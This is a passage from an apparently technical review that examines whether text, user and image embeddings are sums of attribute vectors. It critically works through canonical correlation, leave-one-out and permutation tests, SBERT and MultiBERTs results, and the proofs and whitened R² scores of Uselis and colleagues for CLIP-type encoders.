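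*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same algebra in reverse to read the state of an Othello board from a network's internal vectors. The roles are the 64 squares, and the fillers are empty, current player and opponent. A linear map turns the internal vector into a table, and unbinding recovers the filler for each square from that table. The probe needs 67 vectors and one map, instead of a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and filler. Like other probes, it does not test whether the whole vector is a sum of component vectors.

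The substitution results so far do not distinguish a tensor product from a separate, unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. To tell them apart, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues withheld some pairs from the fit. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. A tensor product predicts the missing pair's vector from the vectors for C and for third place, whereas unrelated pair vectors would provide no basis for a prediction.

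The baseline is generous to the rival explanation because it assumes that the decoder places every familiar pair correctly and assigns the remaining $n$ letters at random to the remaining $n$ places. The random assignment is correct with probability $1/n!$, or one in six for three unfamiliar pairs. The researchers also ran the test on artificial models whose structure they knew. The approximation extended to new pairs only when the models combined fillers and roles systematically.

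With several unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline for every letter network except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters, for the full stops of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks, the exception being arithmetic. The fits needed an additional penalty that pushes whole groups of parameters towards zero, presumably because long filler and role vectors would otherwise leave the missing pairs undetermined. Some of the letter networks gave very different results from one training run to the next.

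## Leave-one-out tests on words, sentences and user profiles

Withholding combinations from the fit also tests the plain additive model, and this works with attributes already recorded, such as a word's suffixes or a film viewer's age. In *On Compositionality in Data Embedding*, Xu, Guo and Cristianini (2023) proposed two methods and tried them on sentences and on knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked items such as viewers and films. In 2025 Guo and colleagues combined the methods into a two-step procedure. The first step measures how strongly the attribute matrix correlates with the embeddings. The second fits component vectors with one row of the data left out, then uses them to predict the missing embedding. Both steps compare the result with a permuted baseline, the score for shuffled attributes.

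### Canonical correlation analysis

An ordinary correlation compares two lists of numbers, but the attribute matrix $A$ and the embedding matrix $U$ both have many columns. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) turns each matrix into one list by taking a weighted sum of its columns. It chooses the weights that make the two lists correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Aw,\;Uv).$$

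Here $w$ has a weight for each attribute value, $v$ has a weight for each coordinate of the embeddings, and corr is the Pearson correlation. The method then finds the pair $w$, $v$ with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

In the four-picture example, a weight of 1 for red and 0 for everything else gives the list (1, 1, 0, 0). The first coordinate of the embeddings is four times that list, (4, 4, 0, 0), so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second pair consists of the list for circles, (0, 1, 0, 1), and the second coordinate plus a quarter of the first, (2, 4, 1, 5), which have a correlation of 0.95.

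Embeddings can have high canonical correlations without being additive. If we add a third coordinate to the four embeddings, 100 for the red square and blue circle and −100 for the other two, both canonical correlations become exactly 1, because a weight on the new coordinate can cancel the interaction. But R² for the additive model falls from 0.96 to less than 0.001. CCA can pick out any direction in the embeddings, however little of their variance lies along it, so it is closer to a measure of decodability than of additivity.

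The search for the best weights also produces high correlations by chance. For $N$ inputs with $n$ attribute columns and $m$ coordinates, if the two matrices are unrelated, the largest correlation is approximately

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{n}{N}\right)}+\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{m}{N}\right)}.$$

This is the square root of a limit that *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) gives for Gaussian data. Guo and colleagues used 2,458 sentences with labels for 47 concepts. For these data, the formula gives 0.52 for the 384-coordinate vectors of SBERT, a version of BERT trained to embed whole sentences, and 0.87 for an OpenAI embedding model with 1,536 coordinates. These values are rough because labels made of zeros and ones are not Gaussian, but they show that a correlation of 0.8 could arise from unrelated data. A larger sample reduces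 this problem because, with the number of columns fixed, the squared correlations between unrelated data shrink in proportion to $1/N$, as *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) explains.

Guo and colleagues left Llama-2-7b out of this step because its vectors are so large, and they suggest reducing the number of dimensions in future work. Besides adding computing time, vectors this large would make the test uninformative. They have 4,096 coordinates and there are only 2,458 sentences, so some set of weights can reproduce almost any list of 2,458 numbers. Every canonical correlation would be 1, whether the labels were correct or shuffled.

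In every case tested, the correct labels gave higher correlations than any of the shuffled ones. For film viewers, the first few correlations were about three times the shuffled baseline. With 6,040 viewers, 50 coordinates and 9 attribute columns, the formula gives a chance level near 0.13. The real correlations would then be about 0.4, so the embeddings contain some demographic information, but not much.

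Guo and colleagues compared word2vec vectors with two other representations of words. The first was an attribute matrix of 81 suffixes for 15,342 words from MorphoLex, a database of word parts. The second was a set of word vectors trained on WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The word2vec vectors correlated with both more strongly than expected by chance, so they reflect both word form and meaning.

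The evidence is strongest for the first correlation in each case. If only one real relation exists, the second correlation in the real data is the largest that chance produces, but it is compared with the second largest that chance produces in the shuffled data. It will therefore tend to be higher even though it reflects no real relation. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) examines a stepwise remedy, which removes the variance that earlier correlations explain before estimating the next one.

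### Predicting the missing embedding

Step two removes row $i$ from both matrices, fits component vectors to the remaining rows with the pseudo-inverse (written $^+$), and adds up the vectors for the attributes of the missing row, $a_i$:

$$X_{-i}=A_{-i}^{+}\,U_{-i},\qquad \hat u_i=a_i X_{-i}.$$

Guo and colleagues repeat this for every row and average the scores. The same calculation predicted (0, 3) for the blue circle in the example with four pictures.

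The meaning of the test depends on what a row is:

| Data | Rows | Columns | What one row represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 90 | 47 | The average of all sentences with the same concepts |
| Film viewers | 14 | 9 | The average of all viewers of one gender and age group |
| Words | 278 | 45 | A single word |

The sentences are requests to a virtual assistant, such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?", which has the labels location, theatre name and genre. Each sentence has three or four labels, and there are 90 different combinations. Each combination has just one row, so leaving out a row also leaves out its combination. The same is true of the viewers, who fall into two genders and seven age groups.

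Some left-out words have the same attributes as a word that stays in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. In a table of suffixes that Guo and colleagues published in 2023, for example, "whimsicality" and "whimsicalities" have identical entries. The list of 278 words contains many such pairs, including "visualization" and "visualizations".

Xu and colleagues had started with a simpler case. They combined 10 subjects, 10 verbs and 10 objects into 1,000 sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat", and fitted one vector for each of the 30 words. According to the 2023 paper by Guo and colleagues, which presents the experiment again, the predictions for left-out sentences had an average cosine of 0.984 with the SBERT embeddings. The nearest of the 1,000 embeddings was the right one 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for shuffled labels. (The discussion at the end of the same paper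 gives 77% and 64% instead, and does not explain the difference.)

The retrieval result is impressive because 27 of the other sentences differ from the right one in a single word. The fit also accounts for most of the variance. The loss was 100 with the correct labels and at least 336 with shuffled ones, which implies an R² of about 0.7 if the loss is a squared distance, as in the paper's formula, or about 0.9 if the researchers took the square root. But the grid is an ideal case because every combination occurs, the sentences share one template, and the labels name the words themselves. Each word also appears in only one role, so a bag of words would pass the test, and the result can't show whether the embeddings encode word order.

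### The permutation test

Guo and colleagues shuffle the rows of the attribute matrix 100 times and repeat the whole leave-one-out procedure after each shuffle to see what scores arise by chance. If the correct pairing beats all 100 shuffles, they reject the hypothesis that attributes and embeddings are independent and report $p<0.01$.

The embeddings of the four pictures can be matched with the four descriptions in 24 ways, which give only three different held-out errors (2, 6 and 8.2). The correct matching has the lowest error, 2, but a random shuffle would do equally well a third of the time. So with this little data, no result could have a p-value below 1/3.

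Larger data sets allow far more matchings, and the number of shuffles then sets the limit. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the p-value as

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

where $m$ is now the number of shuffles and $b$ is how many of them score at least as well as the correct pairing. If attributes and embeddings really are independent, the correct pairing is just one more random pairing. It is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$, so it comes first with probability $1/(m+1)$. With 100 shuffles that is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and no result can have a lower p-value, however far it lies above the baseline. (Repeated draws of the same shuffle lower the exact value very slightly.) The reported $p<0.01$ is therefore correct, but only just. For the word correlations in step one, Guo and colleagues used 50 shuffles, so the lowest possible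 value was 1/51, or about 0.02, and those results cannot be significant at the 1% level.

The limit matters more when researchers run many tests, as Phipson and Smyth stress. Guo and colleagues tested seven layers of SBERT, so a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would raise 0.0099 to 0.069, above the usual 5% threshold. A few thousand shuffles would avoid this and take little computation with only 90 rows.

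Even a very low p-value would be limited evidence, because it only rules out complete independence. If the blue circle moves to (0, 50), the errors for the three matchings become 47, 47.7 and 51. The correct matching still has the lowest error, even though its prediction is far off. So embeddings can pass the test even if they depend on the attributes in a strongly non-additive way. The size of the gap between the real score and the permuted baseline is more informative than its statistical significance.

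### Scores for sentences, viewers and words

For sentence embeddings, Guo and colleagues averaged all the token vectors in the last layer of SBERT or Llama-2-7b, or used the vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Hits@5 is again the share of predictions for which the correct embedding is among the five nearest.

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, permuted | Hits@5 | Hits@5, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
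| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.59 | 0.041 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.52 | 0.047 |

For all three models, sums of concept vectors identify the right combination far more often than chance, but for 41 to 48% of the combinations, the right one is not among the top five candidates. Llama has the lowest Hits@5 and the highest cosine, but its cosine is 0.815 even with the wrong labels.

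There is more than one way to correct for the baseline, and the choice changes the ranking. Llama improves on its permuted cosine by 0.12, SBERT by 0.29. Guo and colleagues also use a normalised cosine, which divides the improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\frac{\cos_{\text{real}}-\cos_{\text{permuted}}}{1-\cos_{\text{permuted}}}.$$

Llama scores highest by this measure, at 0.65 compared with 0.56 for the other two models. Guo and colleagues describe Llama's gain over the baseline as less substantial, which is true of the plain difference and of Hits@5, but not of the normalised score. The models' results are too close for this experiment to rank them.

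The film viewers' embeddings come from a million ratings in the MovieLens data set. In the 2025 experiment, the predicted averages for left-out groups had a cosine of 0.97 with the real ones, and 94% of the predictions were nearest to the right group. (Getting 13 of the 14 groups right would be 93%, so the 94% may be an average over several runs.) *EXTRACT* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had used the same 14 groups and found a higher cosine, 0.998, but a lower retrieval accuracy, 79%. With shuffled labels, the cosine was still between 0.965 and 0.990, so it could hardly distinguish a good fit from a bad one, but retrieval accuracy was never above 14%.

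The word vectors gave the weakest results. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.44 with the real vectors, which was still higher than with any of the shuffled labels. The loss was 39.85, only 9% below the lowest loss from shuffled labels, 43.91. In the 2023 experiment on the same number of words, the right word was among the ten nearest for 33% of the predictions, compared with at most 8% for shuffled labels. Guo and colleagues give "weight" plus "y" plus "ly" for "weightily" as an example, but they acknowledge that the scores are low and that roots and suffixes leave much of the information unexplained.

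The choice of words may account for part of this. The attribute matrix is supposed to have a column for each root and each suffix, but it has only 45 columns, and the words in the published list have well over 45 different roots. Some columns must be missing or combined, and the paper does not say which. Many roots, such as those of "surgically" and "tyrannically", also occur in only one of the 278 words. When the test leaves out "surgically", the other words provide no information about its root, so the prediction can use only the vectors for its suffixes. That prediction would be poor even if word2vec vectors were exact sums.

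### The drop at SBERT's last layer

Guo and colleagues also applied the sentence test to each layer of SBERT, scaling every sentence vector to length 1. The last columns of the table show the normalised cosine and Hits@5.

| Layer | Cosine | Cosine, permuted | Difference | Normalised cosine | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 0.493 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.070 | 0.523 | 0.57 |
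| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 0.577 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.107 | 0.642 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 0.652 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.658 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.564 | 0.59 |

They conclude that additivity increases through the layers, peaks at layer 4 or 5, and drops abruptly at the last layer. They suggest that the last layer specialises in the task the model was trained for.

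The raw cosine falls sharply, from 0.941 to 0.776, but the permuted cosine falls even more, so the difference between them rises from 0.114 to 0.290, the largest in the table. Most of the drop is therefore a change in how similar all the vectors are to each other. We would expect this, since SBERT's training compares sentences by the cosine of their last-layer vectors and so pushes unrelated sentences apart. The normalised cosine still falls, from 0.658 to 0.564, and Hits@5 falls from 0.62 to 0.59, which suggests a modest rather than abrupt decline in additivity.

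The rise through the earlier layers is clearest in the normalised cosine, which increases at every step up to layer 5. Hits@5 is less reliable because there are only 90 combinations, so each one changes the score by 1.1 percentage points. The whole range from 0.57 to 0.66 is a difference of about eight combinations.

### Does additivity grow during training?

Guo and colleagues also state that additivity increases steadily during training. For sentences, their evidence comes from the MultiBERTs, which are retrained copies of BERT saved at different points in training. They represented each sentence by the vector of its opening marker.

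| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, permuted | Difference | Normalised cosine | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 0.1065 | 0.468 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 0.1049 | 0.461 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 0.0878 | 0.524 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 0.0396 | 0.466 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 0.0444 | 0.490 | 0.48 |

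The table does not show a steady increase. The cosine rises from 0.879 at 20,000 steps to 0.954 at the end, but the permuted cosine rises faster, so the difference between them shrinks by more than half. The normalised cosine fluctuates between 0.46 and 0.52 with no clear trend, and Hits@5 is lower at the end than at 20,000 steps.

Guo and colleagues also point to the L2 loss, which falls from 65 at 20,000 steps to 21 at the end of training. However, the loss was 29 before training, so by this measure the untrained network is more additive than the partly trained one. If the vectors become more alike after 20,000 steps, as the rising permuted cosine suggests, the loss will fall even if additivity doesn't change.

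Guo and colleagues attribute the untrained network's high cosine to initialisation, since shuffled labels do equally well, and infer that the embeddings do not capture relations between concepts. But the network's Hits@5 is 0.44, about ten times the permuted value of 0.042 and the same as after a million steps of training. The sums of concept vectors therefore do predict something about the untrained embeddings, which the cosine does not detect because the vectors are almost identical.

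This is probably because the output of a network with random weights still depends on which words a sentence contains. Requests that mention a theatre tend to share words such as "movie", and each word has its own random but fixed input vector. The opening marker's vector includes a small contribution from every word, so it would depend on the words in a roughly additive way even before training. Uselis and colleagues found that the embeddings of an image network with random weights were also partly additive.

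Training seems to change the embeddings in the first 20,000 steps. The difference in cosine grows from almost nothing to 0.11, so information about concepts takes up a much larger share of each vector. Hits@5 also rises by about ten combinations, though it later falls back. This early change is compatible with the claim that training strengthens additive structure, but the results level off or decline in all the later rows.

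The film viewers' canonical correlations were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after 5, so training on ratings does bring more demographic information into the embeddings. But a higher canonical correlation can occur with a worse additive fit, as the example with the third coordinate showed.

### What averaging removes

The scores for sentences and viewers describe averages, not individual embeddings. Each of the 90 combinations averages about 27 sentences, and each of the 14 viewer groups averages about 430 people. If individual variation is random, averaging over 430 people makes it about 21 times smaller. The group averages then mostly reflect gender and age, plus whatever else differs systematically between the groups. Gender and age could therefore explain very little of any one viewer's embedding, even though the cosine for these averages is 0.97.

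Predictions for individuals are much less accurate. In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on individual viewers' embeddings, with equal numbers in each class. The classifiers identified gender with 73% accuracy and occupation with 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that a user embedding can be reconstructed from gender and age, but their experiment shows this only for the average embedding of a group.

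Adding occupation to gender and age divides the viewers into 241 groups of about 25 people each. Retrieval accuracy then fell from 79% to 23%, and the loss was only 5% lower than the best result from shuffled labels. This drop doesn't show that occupation combines less additively than age, because smaller groups leave more individual variation in the averages and there are more groups to choose from. Guessing would find the right group 7% of the time among 14 groups and 0.4% among 241, so 23% is a larger multiple of chance than 79% was.

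*EXTRACT* also used group averages to remove information. In embeddings of scientific papers, a classifier could name the conference where a paper appeared with 55% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the embeddings of all papers from each conference by a constant vector, so that every conference had the same average. Accuracy fell to 10%, slightly below the 13% baseline, while Hits@10 for predicting links between items fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Under the additive model, subtracting a constant vector for each conference is the right way to remove this information. But a linear classifier depends heavily on differences between averages, so it would lose most of its accuracy even if papers from different conferences also differed in ways that no constant shift could remove.

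### Incomplete lists of attributes

The concept labels record only what kind of information a sentence contains. A request for an adventure film and one for a comedy both have the label "genre", and no label indicates whether the speaker wants to find a film or book a ticket. The vector for "genre" can therefore represent only the average effect of naming a genre. This and the averaging make the test much coarser than the one with "The cat sat on the mat", where the labels identified the words.

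An attribute missing from the labels can lower the score if it varies independently of them, because it adds to the residual. It can also raise the score if it follows from the labels, because the fitted vectors absorb it. A theatre name, for example, implies that the conversation is about films, so the vector for "theatre name" can include what conversations about films have in common. A sum that recovered only the topic might place the right combination among the nearest five, since few of the other combinations would concern films. The permuted baseline cannot rule this out, because shuffling the labels destroys the topic along with everything else. The label-overlap baseline that Xue and colleagues later used for sound recordings would be a better check, because it would recover the topic too.

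Guo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that people choose the concepts and that some are hard to define, so a failure does not necessarily mean the composition function is non-linear. Their method tests only addition. The text data are all in English, so the results may not carry over to languages with richer word forms. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Embedding Relational Representations*, Guo describes the results more cautiously than in the papers, writing that sentence embeddings are "partly" the sum of word embeddings.

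Adding a column for each pair of concepts would help separate the possible causes of failure. If the extra columns improved predictions for held-out combinations, the concepts would be interacting. Otherwise, a missing attribute or noise would be more likely. But the sentence data have only 90 combinations, far too few to estimate the effects of all 1,081 pairs of the 47 concepts. A complete grid like that of Xu and colleagues has enough data, since each pair of words, such as "cat" and "sat", occurs in ten sentences.

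## Additive structure in image encoders

A graphics program can draw every combination of colour, shape and position, whereas text collections rarely contain every combination of attributes. This makes image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, well suited to measuring additivity. Trager and colleagues recover component vectors by averaging over a complete grid of attribute combinations. They studied CLIP, but mostly its caption embeddings.

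Their direct evidence of additivity comes from three-dimensional plots. They embedded small sets of captions, such as the six pairings of three colours with two objects, and the edges between the plotted vectors came out roughly parallel. However, six points can span five dimensions, and exactly additive ones would span only three, so a plot of the three main dimensions can hide much of any deviation from additivity.

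They also prove when caption embeddings are exactly additive. CLIP compares a caption $x$ with an image $y$ by the dot product of their embeddings, which defines a joint probability:

$$\log p(x,y) = u_x\cdot v_y + \text{constant}.$$

If the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are additive exactly when the attributes are independent given any image. As in the proofs about word vectors, the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. Independence is plausible for a photograph of a single red car, where "red" is more probable than "blue" by the same factor whatever object the caption names. It fails for a photograph of a red car next to a blue house, where "red car" and "blue house" are both probable but "red house" is not.

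Sums of component vectors can select the same caption for an image as the full caption embeddings, even if those embeddings are far from additive. Trager and colleagues prove that this happens when, for that image, the most probable colour is the same whichever object the caption names, and the most probable object is the same whichever colour it names. Good accuracy with sums is therefore weak evidence of small residuals. The averaged vectors did beat CLIP's embeddings of captions with only the adjective or only the noun, identifying 11.5% of the pairs on MIT-States and 10.8% on the shoe data, compared with 10.0% and 8.4%.

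One of their experiments used image embeddings to find a photograph of a particular shirt in a described setting. They embedded the description with the plain word "shirt" and added an offset, the mean image embedding of that shirt minus the mean for all shirts. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the description alone and 0.28 for an earlier method that trains a new word for each item. It fell to 0.22 when they did not subtract the mean for all shirts. CLIP's image and caption embeddings are not well aligned, but an offset between image embeddings apparently has a similar meaning among caption embeddings.

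### Training on part of the grid

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on data sets with two labelled attributes of $n$ values each, such as ten digits and ten colours. Each value occurred in $k$ training combinations, and the combinations formed a cycle. With $k=2$, the first digit came in the first and second colours, the second digit in the second and third, and so on. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design, with a linear classifier for each attribute.

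When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on the six combinations they had been trained on. On the other three, accuracy for digits fell by about 78%. In every data set, accuracy for at least one attribute fell much less, by between 3 and 17%. The networks may have relied on whichever attribute was easier to detect.

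When each value appeared in only one combination, Uselis and colleagues used up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. One combination per value is an extreme case, because if every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, the network cannot learn from the images which label refers to the colour. But extra images also failed to help with two combinations per value on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects.

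With 60,000 images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66% to 95% when the network was trained on 80% of the combinations instead of 40%. R² exceeded 0.8 only when coverage reached about 75%, but that figure comes from the grids with the largest number of values and isn't a general threshold. Networks with three values failed on digits after training on two thirds of the combinations. Accuracy also improved with more values when the number of combinations per value stayed the same.

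The rise in R² partly reflects the rise in accuracy, because the researchers computed R² over the whole grid, including the unseen combinations. If a network embeds an unseen red 7 as though it were a red 1, the classifier gets the digit wrong and the additive model leaves a large residual. Computing R² on the training combinations alone would separate the two measures.

### Why two combinations per value can be enough

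The 2025 proof that two combinations per value can be enough assumes exact additivity and independent component vectors. To see what additivity contributes, suppose the training pictures show red squares and circles, green circles and triangles, and blue triangles and squares. The missing red triangle follows from three of them:

$$u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{green circle}} + u_{\text{green triangle}} = x_{\text{red}} + x_{\text{triangle}}.$$

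Larger grids need longer chains, but in a cycle some chain connects every colour to every shape. (The proof treats the 20 equations for ten colours and ten shapes as independent. Only 19 are, but the convention that the vectors of each attribute sum to zero supplies the missing one.)

Being able to predict the missing embeddings isn't enough to classify them, because classification also depends on independence. If no colour difference is a combination of shape differences, a linear map can extract the colour part of any sum and ignore the shape part.

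The guarantee also depends on how the combinations are arranged. Suppose two of four colours occur only with two of the four shapes, and the other two colours only with the other two shapes. Each value again has two combinations, but no chain connects the two blocks, so the embeddings of the missing pictures remain unknown. The guarantee holds for the cycle used in the proof and for other connected designs, but not for every choice of two combinations per value. Some connected designs need only one combination for most values. For ten colours and ten shapes, a red picture of every shape and a square in every colour connect all the values with 19 combinations, one fewer than the cycle.

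With real embeddings, each link in a chain adds a residual. In a ten-by-ten cycle, the most distant combinations require adding and subtracting nine embeddings, even by the shorter of the two chains, so small deviations can add up to large errors. Uselis and colleagues tried the method on four pretrained encoders. They recovered component vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. On every data set, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one attribute, but no encoder was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best on shapes and sizes.

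### Three requirements and the geometry they force

The two-combination result derives generalisation from additivity. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues instead asked what embeddings must look like if generalisation succeeds. They fixed the encoder, trained only a linear readout with a classifier for each attribute, and imposed three requirements on the readout.

Divisibility requires that, for every combination of attribute values, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those labels. Embeddings therefore need at least $k$ dimensions for $k$ attributes. For example, three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. The number of values per attribute does not change this minimum, because any number of values can lie in order along one line.

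Transferability requires that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies the whole grid correctly. Transferability implies divisibility, but the paper states divisibility separately because it concerns capacity. Stability requires that readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities, not just the same labels, to every input. If one readout assigns a 90% probability to a picture being red, the other must also assign 90%.

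The proposition covers $k$ attributes with two values each, and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The permitted training sets can be of two kinds. One kind contains any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half the grid. The other is a cross, made up of one anchor combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. If all three requirements hold for either kind, the embedding $z_c$ of every combination $c$ satisfies

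$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^k u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

The embeddings are exactly additive, and the offsets for different attributes are perpendicular.

The proof relies on a known theorem about gradient descent. If a linear boundary can separate two classes, long training turns the learned boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. The score for attribute $i$ is $w_i\cdot z+b_i$, scaled so that the nearest points score +1 and −1. The vector $w_i$ is then parallel to the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its points.

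A cross anchored at a red square contains only one blue picture. As the only member of its class, that picture must be one of the points nearest the boundary, so its colour score is exactly 1 or −1. Every picture in the grid is the only one of its colour in some cross, and stability makes the boundary the same for all crosses. All red pictures therefore have the same colour score, and all blue pictures have the opposite score, whatever their other attributes.

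Now let $z$ be the anchor and $z'$ the same picture in the other colour. In the cross around $z$, the shortest line runs from $z'$ to some weighted average $y$ of the pictures that share the colour of $z$. In the cross around $z'$, it runs from $z$ to an average $y'$ of pictures that share the colour of $z'$. Since the boundary is the same, the two lines are parallel and equally long, which gives

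$$y+y' = z+z'.$$

Both pictures on the right are squares and have the full score for square. If either average included a circle, the left side would have a lower score for square than the right, which is impossible. The same argument excludes pictures that differ in any other attribute, so $y$ must be $z$ itself.

The shortest line is therefore the offset between $z$ and $z'$. It depends only on $w_i$, so the offset from blue to red is the same everywhere in the grid. This is the parallelogram condition, which makes the embeddings additive. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the offset for shape is perpendicular to $w_{\text{colour}}$. The offset for colour is parallel to $w_{\text{colour}}$, so the two offsets are perpendicular.

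Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for crosses, but the same steps work for the larger sets if we take every picture of one colour and a single picture of the other. They also prove the converse, that if embeddings are additive with perpendicular offsets, training on either kind of set finds the same correct boundaries every time. A set with just over half the grid is large enough because it must contain, for each attribute, two pictures that differ only in that attribute.

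The proposition doesn't cover attributes with more than two values, and every experiment below includes such attributes. For these attributes, the researchers test a natural extension of the same geometry. The proposition covers a non-linear readout only if all its layers except the last count as part of the fixed encoder.

### How strong the stability requirement is

Stability does most of the work in this proof. Suppose four pictures have these embeddings:

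| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Blue | (2, 0) | (2.5, 1) |

The four embeddings are exactly additive, but the colour offset (2, 0) and the shape offset (0.5, 1) are not perpendicular. If we train a colour classifier without the red circle, the widest-margin boundary is $x=1$. If we leave out the blue circle instead, the boundary is the slanted line $2x-y=2$. Both classifiers label all four pictures correctly, so each transfers to the picture left out of its training. But the first classifies an embedding at (1.2, 1) as blue, and the second classifies it as red. If the circles move to (0, 1) and (2, 1), the offsets become perpendicular and both boundaries lie at $x=1$.

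Correct classification alone does not guarantee exact additivity, because it depends only on which side of each boundary an embedding lies. Uselis and colleagues give examples in which linear classifiers label a whole grid perfectly even though R² is as low as 0.32. The claim in their paper's title, that compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations, holds only if generalisation is defined to include identical probabilities after retraining.

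Real systems do not meet that definition exactly. Classifiers trained on two different sets of ordinary images usually differ slightly, and training only approaches the widest margin. People also rarely retrain a readout on many different sets. CLIP, for example, can classify images with a fixed readout made from embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a cat". The researchers call stability an idealisation and leave an approximate version to future work. Small differences in probability presumably permit only small deviations from additivity, but the proposition does not bound them.

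### Projected and whitened R²

To see how close existing encoders come to this geometry, Uselis and colleagues measured R² for several families of pretrained models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. The main experiments used three complete grids:

| Data set | Pictures | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Simple coloured shapes | 6 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of real objects | 7 | 64,800 |
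| PUG-Animal | Computer-generated animals | 4 | 39,168 |

They transform the embeddings in two steps before computing the score. In the first step, projection, they train a linear probe for every attribute value and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the directions the probes use. This is meant to discard information unrelated to the labelled attributes.

Projection can change the score a lot. In the earlier example, a large third coordinate lowered R² from 0.96 to almost zero. Probes that used only the first two coordinates would bring R² back to 0.96.

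On these grids, however, removing the directions that the probes don't use probably removes some interactions between the labelled attributes from the score, rather than unrelated information. Each data set has exactly one picture for every combination of labelled values, so nothing else varies, and whatever an embedding contains beyond the sum of its component vectors must be an interaction. A high projected R² would therefore show that the directions useful for classification are additive, but not that the whole embedding is.

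The next step is whitening, which makes R² a plain average over directions instead of one weighted by variance, so high-variance directions cannot dominate the score. In an invented example from the paper, two-dimensional embeddings contain no information about one of two attributes, yet R² is 0.991 because the other attribute causes nearly all the variance. Whitening lowers it to 0.564. In another example, where noise partly obscures the additive structure, whitening lowers the score from 0.813 to 0.509. If the embeddings are exactly additive, the score is 1 with or without whitening.

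For the original four pictures, whitening lowers R² only from 0.96 to 0.95, and stretching their horizontal axis no longer changes the score. The whitened R² equals the average of the squared canonical correlations between the attributes and the embeddings, which here are 1 and 0.90. This equality holds in general, so whitened R², like canonical correlation analysis, gives a direction with very little variance as much weight as any other.

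This equal weighting can make an encoder look less additive than it is. The probes for ten horizontal positions can use nine or more directions, but Uselis and colleagues found that the component vectors of ordered attributes, such as position and size, lie mostly in a few dimensions, often one or two. The remaining probe directions contain little additive signal, yet whitening gives them the same weight as the others.

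### Scores of pretrained encoders

The pretrained encoders had projected and whitened R² values of about 0.4 to 0.6. A CLIP-type network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the data set. On each data set, every pretrained encoder scored higher than the random network. Fitting noise is unlikely to explain these scores, because there are far more images than component vectors. The random network's score more likely reflects structure in the images, since even a network with random weights responds in a partly regular way to colour and position.

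Training therefore makes the embeddings more additive in the directions that matter for classification, but about half of the whitened variance is still not additive. If the extended proposition holds for attributes with many values, these encoders must fail at least one of the three requirements.

The researchers also found that the residuals were spread over many directions, with none dominant, and concluded that the unexplained variance "is not structured". But with one picture per combination, the residuals must come from interactions, and interactions between attributes with many values occupy many directions. Adding columns for pairs of values to the attribute matrix would show how much of the remainder comes from pairs. On dSprites this would take only 748 more independent columns, which are easy to fit with 180,000 pictures.

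### Are the components perpendicular?

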